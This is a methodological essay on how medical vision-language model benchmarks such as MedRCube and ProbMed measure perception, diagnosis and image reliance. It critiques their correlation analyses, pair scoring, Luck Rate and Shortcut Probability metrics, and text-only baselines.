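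Bao and colleagues claim that scores fall from level to level. Lingshu-32B's results did not fit this pattern, and the averages for all 33 models fit it only partly. With equal weight for each task, the models average 50% on perception (the first three rows), 54% on semantics (the next two) and 36% on cognition (the last three). Weighting by items gives 56%, 54% and 40%, with perception higher because half of its items are easy modality questions. Cognition is the hardest level on average either way, but the order of the other two depends on the weights. Bao and colleagues also report "blind spots" in basic perception, and suggest that existing datasets rarely emphasise view and protocol. If they are right, familiarity from training explains the scores better than complexity does.

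The scores for locating a region are a doubtful measure of vision. Gemini-3-Pro got 45.3% with the image and 60.0% without it.

### From rankings to clusters

To see which abilities go together, Bao and colleagues divided the benchmark into cells. Each cell is one combination of region, modality and task, such as disease questions on brain MRI. For every pair of cells they calculated Spearman's ρ, which compares how the 33 models rank on the two. Without ties, the formula is

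ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

A clustering algorithm then grouped the cells that correlated most. One cluster was dominated by organ and modality recognition, with a within-cluster mean ρ of 0.405. A second was mostly diagnosis and grading. The mean ρ across clusters was 0.253, which the team describes as a persistent gap between perception and reasoning. A third cluster contained breast imaging and some lung and brain tasks, so task type alone did not explain the grouping.

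The published totals for whole tasks don't show the same gap. Applying the formula to them gives these values:

| Pair of tasks | Levels | ρ across 33 models |
|---|---|---|
| Organ and disease | Semantics and cognition | 0.78 |
| Modality and organ | Perception and semantics | 0.72 |
| Modality and disease | Perception and cognition | 0.67 |
| Abnormality and disease | Both cognition | 0.36 |
| Modality and protocol | Both perception | −0.07 |

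A model's rank on organ questions predicts its rank on disease questions well. Its rank on modality barely predicts its rank on protocol, although both are perception skills. Ranks on abnormality and disease, the nearest equivalents of symptom and disease questions, are only weakly related. InternVL3.5-38B came third on disease but scored no better than chance on abnormality, while Hulu-Med-4B came first on abnormality and 17th on disease.

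Correlations are higher within clusters than across them partly because the algorithm groups cells that correlate. This gap would appear even if the underlying numbers were random, which is one reason to distrust it. With 33 models, two unrelated cells will show a ρ above 0.18 or below −0.18 about a third of the time, so the algorithm can form clusters from chance correlations. A fairer test would form the clusters from half of the models and measure the correlations in the other half.

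Small cells also lower the correlations. MedRCube's cells contain 6,626 items in total, excluding 1,000 from one source that don't fit the scheme. If all 160 combinations existed, the average cell would have 41 items. Many don't exist (all the heart datasets are MRI, for example), so the real average is higher, but cell sizes vary a lot.

The effect of noise is easy to estimate for a cell of 50 items. At an accuracy of about 50%, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 7 points. If the models' real accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, real differences account for two thirds of the variance in the scores:

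reliability = 10² / (10² + 7.1²) ≈ 0.67

When two cells have the same reliability, the correlation between their scores is roughly the real correlation multiplied by that reliability. A real correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.4, close to the mean inside the first cluster. This noise lowers all the correlations, so a low correlation between two small cells is weak evidence that they need different skills. It could also produce a gap between clusters if one cluster had smaller cells or tasks where most models score near chance.

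Of the 33 models, 22 come from six families: InternVL, Qwen-VL, Hulu-Med, HealthGPT, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu. Models in a family usually share much of their training data, so they tend to share strengths and weaknesses and are not independent cases. Counting each family as one case would leave 17 cases and raise the standard error of a correlation near zero from 0.18 to 0.25. The real standard error lies somewhere between. Resampling whole families instead of individual models would give a more realistic margin of error.

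### The brain as an island

Brain tasks correlated weakly with tasks from other regions (mean correlation 0.219) and even more weakly with one another (0.089). This could mean that reading brain images is a separate skill, or even several.

Bao and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared, and sometimes reversed, when they separated the brain tasks by modality. They conclude that brain tasks are unusually varied and make demands that depend on the modality. The variation may simply come from the datasets. Just three supply the 1,229 brain items. One contains CT scans of bleeding, another contains MRI scans of tumours, and the third contains 759 items from brain surgery. The published percentages fit only if all 759 count as ultrasound. Separating the brain tasks by modality therefore also separates them by dataset, so the analysis can't show which of the two matters.

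The models' total scores on brain and non-brain tasks correlated at 0.845. This is compatible with the low correlations between cells, because adding up many cells averages out whatever is peculiar to each one. If every pair of cells correlates at r, the totals of two separate groups of k cells correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 20 cells in each group and r = 0.25, the result is 0.87. So a weak common factor in every cell is enough to make the totals agree closely. For someone choosing a model, a high total on other regions is a good sign for the brain total, but weak evidence of skill at a specific task such as spotting a haemorrhage on CT.

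### Correlations on other benchmarks

Recognition and localisation seem to separate more clearly in eye images. *EyeVQA* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 20,000 questions and found that rankings on recognition corresponded little with rankings on localisation. MedGemma-4B had the second-best score on true-or-false questions (71.1) but scored 6.2 on drawing boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower on true-or-false questions (60.1) and much higher on boxes (46.2).

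However, the study has two localisation tasks, and models that do well on one don't tend to do well on the other. The published scores give a ρ of 0.54 between single-choice questions and pointing to a location, 0.32 between single-choice questions and drawing boxes, and −0.06 between pointing and drawing boxes. If finding things in an eye image were one skill, the last figure should be the highest. The box scores may mainly reflect how well models write coordinates, or the two tasks may have required them to locate different things. With 14 models, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.28, so only large differences between them are informative.

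On general images, *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) found a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between ten models' perception and cognition scores, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.15. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, so one or two models that are far better or worse than the rest can produce a high value. Spearman's uses only the models' rank order, and with ten models a value of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. *Visual Room 2.0* concludes that perception and cognition have no causal link and only rise together with general capacity, but correlations from ten models can't establish that.

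*DatBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between general visual questions and mathematics across 26 models, and −0.19 between mathematics and spatial reasoning. The negative correlation is within one standard error of zero, so it is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that abstract reasoning and accurate perception conflict in training. The difference between the two correlations is large enough to suggest that mathematics shares more with general visual questions than with spatial reasoning.

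### Reasoning mode, size and medical training

Changing one thing about a model and seeing which scores change is more informative than comparing rankings. *Sage-Med* (November 2026) comes closer to this by grouping 68 models by type and comparing their average scores on 45 public benchmarks.

Eight general-purpose models that reason before answering outscored 21 that don't by 16 points on knowledge-intensive questions (college-level questions about medical figures) and by 9.6 points on medical reasoning. On 22 perception benchmarks, the reasoning models averaged 48.09%, compared with 47.55% for the others. More than half of that lead comes from GPT-6.2-Sol's high score on MedSG-Bench, the box-drawing test.

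The two groups differ in much more than reasoning, since one includes GPT-6.2-Sol and a model with a trillion parameters. Four pairs of Qwen3-VL models make a better comparison, because the models in each pair have the same base and size. In all four, the reasoning version did better on knowledge and medical reasoning and worse on both general and specialised image understanding. *Visual Room 2.0* compared four pairs of models on general images and also found that the reasoning versions did worse on perception, by an average of 1.6 points. Unlike the Qwen3-VL pairs, however, they did worse on cognition too, by 0.45 points.

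This is good evidence that some benchmark scores can rise while others stay the same. It doesn't separate diagnosis from perception, because the 22 "perception" benchmarks include many questions about diseases. In one of them, OmniMedVQA, more than half of the items ask for a disease. The knowledge questions also come with images. The contrast is closer to the one SLAKE supported, between seeing and knowing, than to a division into five skills.

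Model size had a similarly uneven effect. Across ten model families in *Sage-Med*, the largest member beat the smallest by 9.9 points on understanding text and 12.4 on reasoning about text, but by only 4.3 on understanding images. This may be because developers often scale up a model mainly by enlarging its language component.

In MedRCube, larger models improved on some skills but not others, and which skills improved depended on the model family. Lingshu-32B beat Lingshu-7B by 14 points on abnormality questions but only matched it on disease questions. InternVL3.5-38B beat the 2-billion-parameter version by 9 points on disease questions but scored 11 points lower on abnormality questions.

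The 22 medical models in *Sage-Med* scored lower on average than the 29 general-purpose ones in all 11 benchmark categories. The gap was largest on knowledge-intensive questions (42.71% against 57.12%) and smallest on report writing (49.22% against 52.19%). *Med-CMR*, which tested 18 models, also found no consistent advantage for medical models. But many of the medical models are older or smaller than their competitors, so the averages don't show how medical training affects a given model. ClinFusion-32B, a medical model, beat the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct-32B on 31 of 43 benchmarks.

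### The same model with and without medical training

MedRCube allows a closer comparison, because Alibaba built the Lingshu models on Qwen2.5-VL and the benchmark includes both at two sizes. The table shows how many points higher or lower Lingshu scored than the model it started from.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| View or plane | +51.7 | +27.3 |
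| Protocol | +20.7 | +4.1 |
| Organ | +16.1 | +9.8 |
| Locating a region | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| Disease | +20.6 | +18.6 |
| Abnormality | +11.5 | +14.0 |
| Severity | −3.0 | −4.4 |

Medical training raised the disease score by about 20 points at both model sizes. It had no clear effect on locating a region or grading severity, where the changes were within the margin of error. The very large gains on view, and the smaller model's gain on protocol, are partly due to Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring far below chance on both tasks.

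The pattern fits what the models practised. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Lingshu*, describe taking labels for anatomy, abnormalities and modality from public imaging datasets and inserting them into question templates. They drew the wrong options from the other labels in the same dataset. MedRCube also builds its items from public datasets and templates, so Lingshu had practised a very similar kind of question. (Modality had little room to improve, at least for the smaller model, which started at 90%.)

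The correlation of 0.78 between organ and disease scores may reflect what developers put in their training sets as much as how the models read images. Training a model on both organ and disease questions will raise both scores, even if the two kinds of question depend on different abilities, and models trained on neither will score low on both.

### The 2025 split into understanding and reasoning

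A more direct approach is to sort questions by the ability they need. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for seven benchmarks in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* One of the seven, a set of difficult medical questions called MedXpertQA, already labels each question as testing understanding or reasoning. The researchers trained a classifier on those labels, used it to sort the questions in the other six, and then tested ten models. They conclude that reasoning scores are consistently lower than understanding scores.

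Their tables show the opposite. The score labelled reasoning is higher than the one labelled understanding in 66 of 70 comparisons, which cover ten models on seven benchmarks. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 78.6% for reasoning on SLAKE and 70.1% for understanding.

Swapped captions would explain the reversal, but the totals are also wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's reported scores are 21.5% and 18.0% on the two parts of MedXpertQA and 22.2% overall, but the overall score must lie between the other two. The figures support neither conclusion until the researchers correct them.

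A classifier trained on long, difficult questions may misclassify short ones such as "Is this an MRI?" by relying on their wording or subject. Doctors could label a few hundred questions from each benchmark to check how often the classifier is right.

### What a crossover proves

The strongest evidence in these results that the skills don't always rise and fall together is a crossover, where one model leads on one task and another model leads on a second, as with InternVL2.5-78B and HealthGPT-L14 on MedBookVQA. On MedRCube, Lingshu-7B beat Gemini-3-Pro by 7.8 points on disease questions but trailed it by 15.8 points on abnormality questions. Both differences are more than five times their standard errors.

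If both scores rose with a single skill, the same model would lead on both tasks. A crossover this large means that at least two things affect the scores.

The second influence could be something other than a medical skill, though. The wrong options for disease and abnormality questions were produced by different methods, and some models may do better with one method's options. Training on similar items can also produce a crossover, as can a tendency to choose a certain kind of wrong answer. Eleven of the 33 models scored below chance on abnormality, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 11.1%, compared with 21.4% for guessing. Something in those questions or options systematically misleads these models, so part of the abnormality ranking reflects how well a model avoids being misled.

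A high correlation between two skills is also ambiguous, because separate skills will rise together if both benefit from a better image encoder, more training data or the ability to follow the answer format. To find out whether one skill depends on the other, researchers would have to train a model on organ questions alone, for example, and see whether its disease score improves on images from datasets it wasn't trained on.

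## Several questions about the same image

Suppose a model is asked to identify the modality and the disease in each of 100 images, and it answers 80% of each type of question correctly. If it fails both questions on the same 20 images, every correct diagnosis comes with the correct modality. If it fails them on two separate sets of 20 images, a quarter of its correct diagnoses come with the wrong modality. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the answers image by image.

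### ProbMed's paired questions

Yan, He and colleagues (2025) used this design for the ProbMed benchmark in *Worse than Random?*. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the leaderboard on the paper's project page lists no model newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

ProbMed has 6,303 images, of which 4,543 are captioned figures from open-access papers and 1,760 are chest X-rays from a public dataset. The images are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest or spine, and half are chest X-rays. GPT-4 extracted the conditions and their positions from the captions. For the chest X-rays from the public dataset, a program converted the boxes around abnormalities into phrases such as "lower left".

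The team then generated 57,132 yes/no questions, about nine per image. Most come in pairs, with a true version and a false version of the same kind of statement. These are the pairs for a brain CT scan with a lesion in the right temporal lobe, slightly shortened:

| Question type | True version (answer: yes) | False version (answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Is this a CT scan? | Is this an MRI? |
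| Organ | Does this show a brain? | Does this show an abdomen? |
| Condition | Is an expansive lesion present in this brain CT scan? | Is leptomeningeal and gyral calcification present in this brain CT scan? |
| Position | Is the expansive lesion in the right temporal lobe? | Is the expansive lesion in the right thalamus? |

"Condition" covers both findings and diseases, so ProbMed can't separate symptom questions from disease questions. A fifth type of question asks whether the image shows any abnormality, and these questions aren't paired with a false version. Healthy images get only the false version of the condition question and no position question.

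A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. This strict pair accuracy is meant to expose models that agree with whatever the question suggests. Two medical experts checked 1,090 of the questions and answers and judged 97.8% of them correct. Removing the faulty ones changed GPT-4o's score on that sample by only 0.04 points.

### Strict scores and the habit of answering yes

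The table gives the results for five of the twelve models. Abnormality scores are ordinary accuracy, because those questions are unpaired.

| Question type | Published chance level | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | CheXagent | LLaVA-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 25.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 37.3% | 25.3% |
| Organ | 25.0% | 68.1% | 71.7% | 75.7% | 33.8% | 41.9% |
| Abnormality | 50.0% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
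| Condition | 35.7% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 27.9% | 28.5% | 0.4% |
| Position | 36.5% | 24.1% | 22.4% | 18.4% | 7.5% | 0.1% |

A model that always answers yes gets every true version right and every false version wrong, so its strict pair accuracy is 0%. LLaVA-v1's scores near zero therefore don't mean that its answers contained less information than random guesses. Yan, He and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *Worse than Random?*, also reported accuracy on the true versions alone. On position questions about abdominal CT scans, LLaVA-v1 scored 99.83% on the true versions and 0% on the pairs.

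The same effect occurs in milder forms. If a model ignores the image and answers yes with probability y, it gets a pair right with probability y(1 − y). That is 25% when y is 0.5 but only 9% when y is 0.9. A preference for one answer can therefore push a score below chance. *Medical-Checklist* avoids this problem by having the model choose between a right and a wrong caption, so it can't accept both.

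The claim in the paper's title also depends on the chance levels, two of which look too high. Flipping a coin for each question gets both halves of a pair right 25% of the time, so chance on position questions should be 25%, not 36.5%. Chance on condition questions is slightly above 25% because healthy images have only one such question. ProbMed has 1,126 more "no" questions than "yes" questions, which implies about 1,126 healthy images, or 18% of the total. Chance is then 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 25%, or about 29.5%. By this calculation, GPT-4o was at chance on both types, but Gemini Pro was still below chance on position.

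GPT-4o also did better than chance on individual position questions, with accuracy between 59.8% and 70.5% for every combination of organ and modality. On chest X-rays it got 60.0% of these questions right but only 21.8% of the pairs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 36% of the pairs right, so it must often have given the same answer to both versions of a question. Its answers reflected some information about where abnormalities were, but not enough to reject a false position reliably.

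Requiring two right answers lowers any imperfect score, even without bias. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 76.3% on single questions to 55.6% when both answers in a pair had to be right. A model with 76.3% accuracy and independent errors would get 58% of pairs right, so the scoring rule alone would produce most of the 21-point drop.

The organ scores are surprisingly low for models that recognise the modality so well. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on brain MRI and 93.7% on brain CT, but 63.0% on chest X-rays and 35.9% on chest MRI. The wording of the questions is probably part of the reason. A chest X-ray also shows part of the spine and the upper abdomen, so "yes" is a defensible answer to "Does this show a spine?" even if the answer key has "no". Brain scans rarely have this ambiguity. If the wording did lower the scores, the 68% understates how well GPT-4o recognised anatomy.

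### Accuracy after passing the earlier questions

Yan, He and colleagues calculated conditional accuracy to follow the steps of a diagnosis, counting only the images on which a model had answered the earlier questions correctly. Gemini Pro scored 67.1% on abnormality after getting both modality and organ right. It scored 40.0% on condition when it had also answered the abnormality question correctly, and 26.4% on position when it had also answered the condition question correctly. GPT-4V scored 66.1% on abnormality and 36.9% on condition.

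GPT-4V's published result for position questions is unusable because its accuracy and all three error percentages are identical to Gemini Pro's for condition questions. The 2024 version contains the same duplication, and its description of Gemini Pro's condition errors matches those figures, so the mistake is probably in the GPT-4V row.

The team concludes that the models become more vulnerable to hallucination (accepting or inventing things that aren't in the image) as the diagnosis proceeds. Some of the fall in accuracy is due to the scoring, because chance accuracy falls from 50% on abnormality questions to about 30% on condition and 25% on position. But Gemini Pro's margin over chance also shrinks, from 17 points to 10 and then to 1.

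Conditional accuracy alone can't show that the earlier answers matter. It needs to be compared with accuracy on the images where the model got an earlier question wrong, which isn't reported. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that accuracy for Gemini Pro. The breakdown by image type lists abnormality results for 2,251 images, of which 1,948 are chest X-rays. Gemini Pro answered both basic questions correctly on about three quarters of all the chest X-rays. To reach its overall abnormality score, which differs slightly between the two versions of the paper, it must have scored between 38% and 49% on the rest.

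Gemini Pro did perhaps 20 to 30 points better on abnormality questions after passing the basic questions. This is some evidence that success on the two kinds of question goes together. It could also be due to answer bias, because a model that tends to answer yes will fail the false organ question and then call a healthy chest abnormal.

ProbMed has a more basic problem as a test of sequential diagnosis, because its later questions reveal the answers to earlier ones. "Is an expansive lesion present in this brain CT scan?" identifies the modality and the organ, and the position question also names the condition. A model that mistook the scan for an MRI is given the correct modality before it has to look for the lesion.

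### Borrowed descriptions

The researchers also tried to find out why the weaker models failed. In one experiment, each model described the image and then used its own description to answer, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.51 points, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, a medical model, went from 40% to 55%. In another experiment, the open models received descriptions written by GPT-4o, and their accuracy rose by an average of 9.44 points over the baseline.

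Yan, He and colleagues conclude that poor visual understanding was a major limitation. The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the two averages cover the same models, models could get more than two thirds of the gain from their own descriptions, which gave them no better view of the image. GPT-4o's descriptions also contain medical knowledge, and one that begins "This chest X-ray shows" already contains the answers to the modality and organ questions. A cleaner test would supply only visual facts, such as the brightness and outline of a region, and score each question type separately.

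GPT-4o itself lost 3.55 points when it had to describe the image first. The researchers suggest it was already reasoning internally. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) offers another possible explanation for such losses. If the description contains a mistake, the model may rely increasingly on its own text and less on the image, so later steps drift further from what the image shows.

### Luck Rate and Shortcut Probability

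MedRCube includes a same-image test with multiple-choice questions, which avoid the bias towards answering yes. Bao and colleagues selected 300 images with 900 questions in total. Each image has at least one basic question (from the perception or semantics level) and at least one cognition question, such as a disease question. For each pair of basic and cognition questions, they recorded whether the model got both right, one right or neither.

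Suppose a model gives these results on 100 images:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic answer right | 60 | 15 |
| Basic answer wrong | 15 | 10 |

Luck Rate is the share of right diagnoses that come with a wrong basic answer:

Luck Rate = 15 / (60 + 15) = 20%

Shortcut Probability is the share of wrong basic answers that come with a right diagnosis:

Shortcut Probability = 15 / (15 + 10) = 60%

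Bao and colleagues define a model's "rationality" as 100% minus its Luck Rate. Scores ranged from 24.1% to 99.3%. Lingshu, GPT-5.1 and the Qwen and HuatuoGPT models scored above 90%, while LLaVA-Med and MedDr-40B scored below 40%. The team takes these low scores as a sign of ungrounded guesses or overfitting.

A high Luck Rate is hard to interpret because it depends mostly on how often the model fails the basic questions. If the two answers were independent, the Luck Rate would equal the error rate on the basic questions, whatever the model's skill at diagnosis. LLaVA-Med scored 22.0% and MedDr-40B 29.2% on modality across the whole benchmark, so Luck Rates above 60% are unsurprising. LLaVA-Med was probably guessing, but its near-chance scores on almost every task are already evidence of that.

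The choice of basic question matters for the same reason. Most models scored close to chance on protocol questions, so if each diagnosis were paired with a protocol question, most of the correct diagnoses from nearly every model would count as lucky. The leading models had rationality scores above 90%, so the subset's basic questions must be mostly easy ones, probably about modality and organ.

### A correlation that is partly built in

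Bao and colleagues claim that better models rely more on shortcuts that bypass the image. They found a correlation of 0.693 between diagnostic accuracy and Shortcut Probability across models, and they attribute some gains in performance to these shortcuts.

Shortcut Probability is a model's diagnostic accuracy on the images where it got the basic question wrong. If the two answers were independent, it would equal the model's overall diagnostic accuracy, apart from random variation. A model that guessed among four options would then have a Shortcut Probability of 25%, and one that diagnosed 90% of images correctly would have 90%. The guessing model would appear less dependent on shortcuts.

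The team cites Gemini-3-Pro's figure of 57.9% as an example of high shortcut dependence in a leading model. The model's accuracy on all of MedRCube's disease questions is also 57.9%. If the subset's questions were about as hard as the full set, independence would predict the same figure.

The reported correlation of 0.693 is very weak evidence that stronger models take more shortcuts, because a rough calculation gives a similar value without any such trend. The models' disease scores on the full benchmark have a standard deviation of 11 points. If each model failed the basic question on 20 to 30 of 300 images and its two answers were independent, random variation in such small groups would lower the correlation from 1 to about 0.7 to 0.8.

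The team's formal argument has a related gap. The team contrasts "ideal evolution", in which a model improves by getting both answers right on more images with no increase in lucky diagnoses, with "opportunistic evolution", in which lucky diagnoses increase too. They predict that Shortcut Probability should not rise with accuracy under ideal evolution. The invented figures below show why this doesn't follow.

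| Result on 100 images | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 75 |
| Only the basic answer right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the diagnosis right | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Luck Rate | 27% | 12% |
| Shortcut Probability | 38% | 67% |

The stronger model has more fully correct results and fewer lucky diagnoses, so it meets the definition of ideal evolution. Its Shortcut Probability still rises from 38% to 67%, because the number of images with both answers wrong falls even faster than the number of lucky diagnoses.

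### A better comparison

A more useful measure is the difference in diagnostic accuracy between images where the model answered the basic question correctly and images where it did not. In the first example, the model correctly diagnosed 60 of the 75 images with a correct basic answer (80%) and 15 of the 25 with a wrong one (60%). The 20-point gap measures how strongly a correct diagnosis is associated with a correct basic answer. If the two were independent, the gap would be zero, however accurate the model was.

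A model's diagnostic accuracy, Luck Rate and Shortcut Probability on the subset are enough to calculate this gap. For example, if accuracy is 75% and the Luck Rate is 20%, the model gets only the diagnosis right on 15 of every 100 images and both answers right on 60. If the Shortcut Probability is 60%, those 15 are three fifths of the images with a wrong basic answer, so the model gets both answers wrong on 10. On the remaining 15, it gets only the basic answer right. Repeating this for all the models would show whether the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, as it should if the "gamblers" claim is right.

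The gap would need a margin of error. With 75 and 25 images in the two groups, a 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so even the example is compatible with no relationship. Strong models get so few basic questions wrong that their accuracy after a wrong answer is very uncertain.

A gap can also appear when neither answer depends on the other. Suppose a model answers 90% of basic questions and 80% of diagnosis questions correctly on 50 X-rays, but only 50% and 40% on 50 ultrasound images, and that the two answers are independent within each modality. Over all 100 images, the model diagnoses 66% correctly after a right basic answer and 47% after a wrong one. This 19-point gap arises only because the model does worse on both questions with ultrasound. An evaluator should therefore compare images of the same modality, ideally from the same dataset.

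### Whether a diagnosis needs the name of the modality

Calling a correct diagnosis "lucky" assumes that a model must get the basic question right to reach it. This is partly reasonable, because brightness means different things in different modalities, and a doctor who mistook an MRI slice for a CT scan could confuse fluid with blood or bone. A diagnosis that contradicts the model's own answer about the organ is also suspect.

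However, a model could interpret brightness correctly without being able to name the technique. It could learn how tumours look on MRI and on CT, and still choose the wrong name when asked about the modality. Some diagnoses also require very little information about the technique, since a bone in two pieces is recognisable as a fracture on either an X-ray or a CT scan.

CheXagent, which was trained only on chest X-ray images, is a counterexample in ProbMed. On chest X-rays, it had the highest scores of the models tested for abnormality (76.6%) and condition (42.8%), but its strict pair accuracy on the same images was only 53.7% for modality and 39.6% for organ. GPT-4o scored 98.0% on modality but 62.0% on abnormality and 32.1% on condition. CheXagent probably learned to look for abnormalities without learning to answer questions about modality because it never had to distinguish chest X-rays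 from anything else during training.

ProbMed reports that CheXagent's expertise also carried over to other modalities. Its condition scores were 3 points higher on chest MRI than on MRI of other organs, and 4 points higher on chest CT than on other CT scans. But there were only 40 chest MRI images, so 3 points is about one image. The CT comparison is more credible because it uses 548 chest images, but the model got only 18.6% of those right under strict scoring. These results only weakly support the idea that CheXagent has a skill in reading chest images that is independent of modality.

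A model may also answer a modality question wrongly even though it has the information to answer correctly. *MedProb* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from numbers in a model's intermediate layers. The probes helped most on simple visual questions, such as those about modality or whether an organ was present, where these layers contained the signal for the right answer but the model's written answer was wrong. With 50 labelled examples, probes for all three models tested scored above 71% on a pathology benchmark. A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use, so its success doesn't prove that the model relied on the modality to make a diagnosis. But the probes' success does mean that a wrong answer about modality is poor evidence that the diagnosis was a guess.

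Some basic questions are much more plausible prerequisites for a diagnosis than modality is. If a model diagnoses a lung tumour but can't identify or locate the mass, it has probably relied on something other than the mass. Bao and colleagues pool different kinds of basic question and acknowledge that their measure checks consistency between tasks but doesn't verify that the model used the right part of the image. Separate results for each kind of question pair would be more informative, since a wrong organ and a wrong imaging plane shouldn't count equally against a diagnosis.

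The answers may also not directly influence each other. In MedRCube's standard prompt, the model gets one question with its options and replies with a letter, so a mistake about modality isn't in the input when the model answers the disease question. Zhou and colleagues also tested formats in which a model answers several questions together or has its earlier answers in its input.

Testing whether one step is a prerequisite for another requires changing the earlier step. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) contains more than a million true and false statements about PET/CT scans, divided into anatomy, lesions, lesion features and diagnosis. Its main scores treat each step separately, and false statements outnumber true ones by more than two to one, so a model that rejected everything would score about 70%. Some tests, however, add the correct statement from the previous step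 to the question. If this addition improved diagnosis mainly on scans where the model had got the previous step wrong, it would be much better evidence of a prerequisite than any correlation between answers.

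## Controlled changes to the image or the prompt

A model's answers about unaltered images can show which skills tend to go together, but not what each answer depended on. To find that out, researchers change either the image or the wording of the question, keep the other fixed, and check which answers change.

### Taking the image away

The simplest experiment is to ask the same question without its image, which gives the text-only baseline. The result depends on what the model is told. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images without telling the models and kept prompts that referred to an image. In a separate test with no extra instructions, leading models confidently described details of nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks tested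 than when they removed the image silently. A baseline that asks for a guess can therefore understate how much a model gets from the text. The MedBookVQA team only asked a model whether each question was answerable, which made their filter even more lenient.

When the images were removed, four leading models of late 2025 kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, three of them medical. The table shows three of those models on MedXpertQA-MM (difficult clinical questions) and MicroVQA (microscopy questions). The scores without images are calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

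| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

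Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores with images and the worst without them. By these counts, it is an exception to Asadi and colleagues' statement that every model scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. Gemini 3 Pro gained 39.9 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images is also misleading, because it ignores guessing. A model that scores 80% on yes/no questions with images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, keeps 63% of its accuracy even though it gets no useful information from the text. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, but only 52% after correction for a chance level of 20%. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, since clinical questions often describe the patient and a doctor would use that description too.

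A model can correctly answer questions about even a plain X-ray without seeing the image. A language model with 3 billion parameters, which can't accept images, was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. On unseen test questions, it beat every image-reading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in ReXVQA's questions, so the result is a reason for caution about that benchmark but little evidence of how an ordinary model answers.

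To clean the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so chance alone could explain much of that loss. The cleaning also leaves only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone. A model that still gives the text some weight will do badly on these questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA. The cleaned scores probably understate how well the models use images.

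In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for textual clues to the answers in 7,706 questions from six medical collections. A panel of open models averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options, so the image added less than nine points. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. Editing the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and in the new errors the models chose the wrong options that the team had rewritten. The models had evidently been using length as a clue. Wang and colleagues also built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Without the image, models score 5.2% on this set, far below chance, so it probably also favours questions with misleading text.

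On PMC-VQA, small models get much less from the text. *LiteMedCoT-VL* reports that Qwen3-VL-2B scored 48.7% with images and 32.9% without them, which is about the score for always answering B. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that most models did better on Polish medical examinations without the image than without the question. That isn't surprising, since a model given only an image and four options has to infer the question.

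### Which types of question need the image

Some types of question are probably easier than others to answer without the image. The options for a modality question are short names such as CT and MRI, so their length reveals less about the correct answer than the length of options that describe findings. For disease questions, a model can often guess the answer from the patient's age or how common each disease is.

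There is little evidence by question type. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) reports text-only scores by category for questions about three-dimensional brain MRI. Balancing the answers to each question template cut text-only accuracy from over 80% to 44.6%, compared with 39.5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower for measurement (38.7%), demographic questions about age or sex (37.8%) and multi-step reasoning (33.5%). The paper concludes that any further accuracy in these categories must come from the image. However, the 39.5% is an average over yes/no and four-option questions. In a category with mostly four-option questions, chance is closer to 25%, so a text-only score of 33.5% could still partly reflect clues in the wording.

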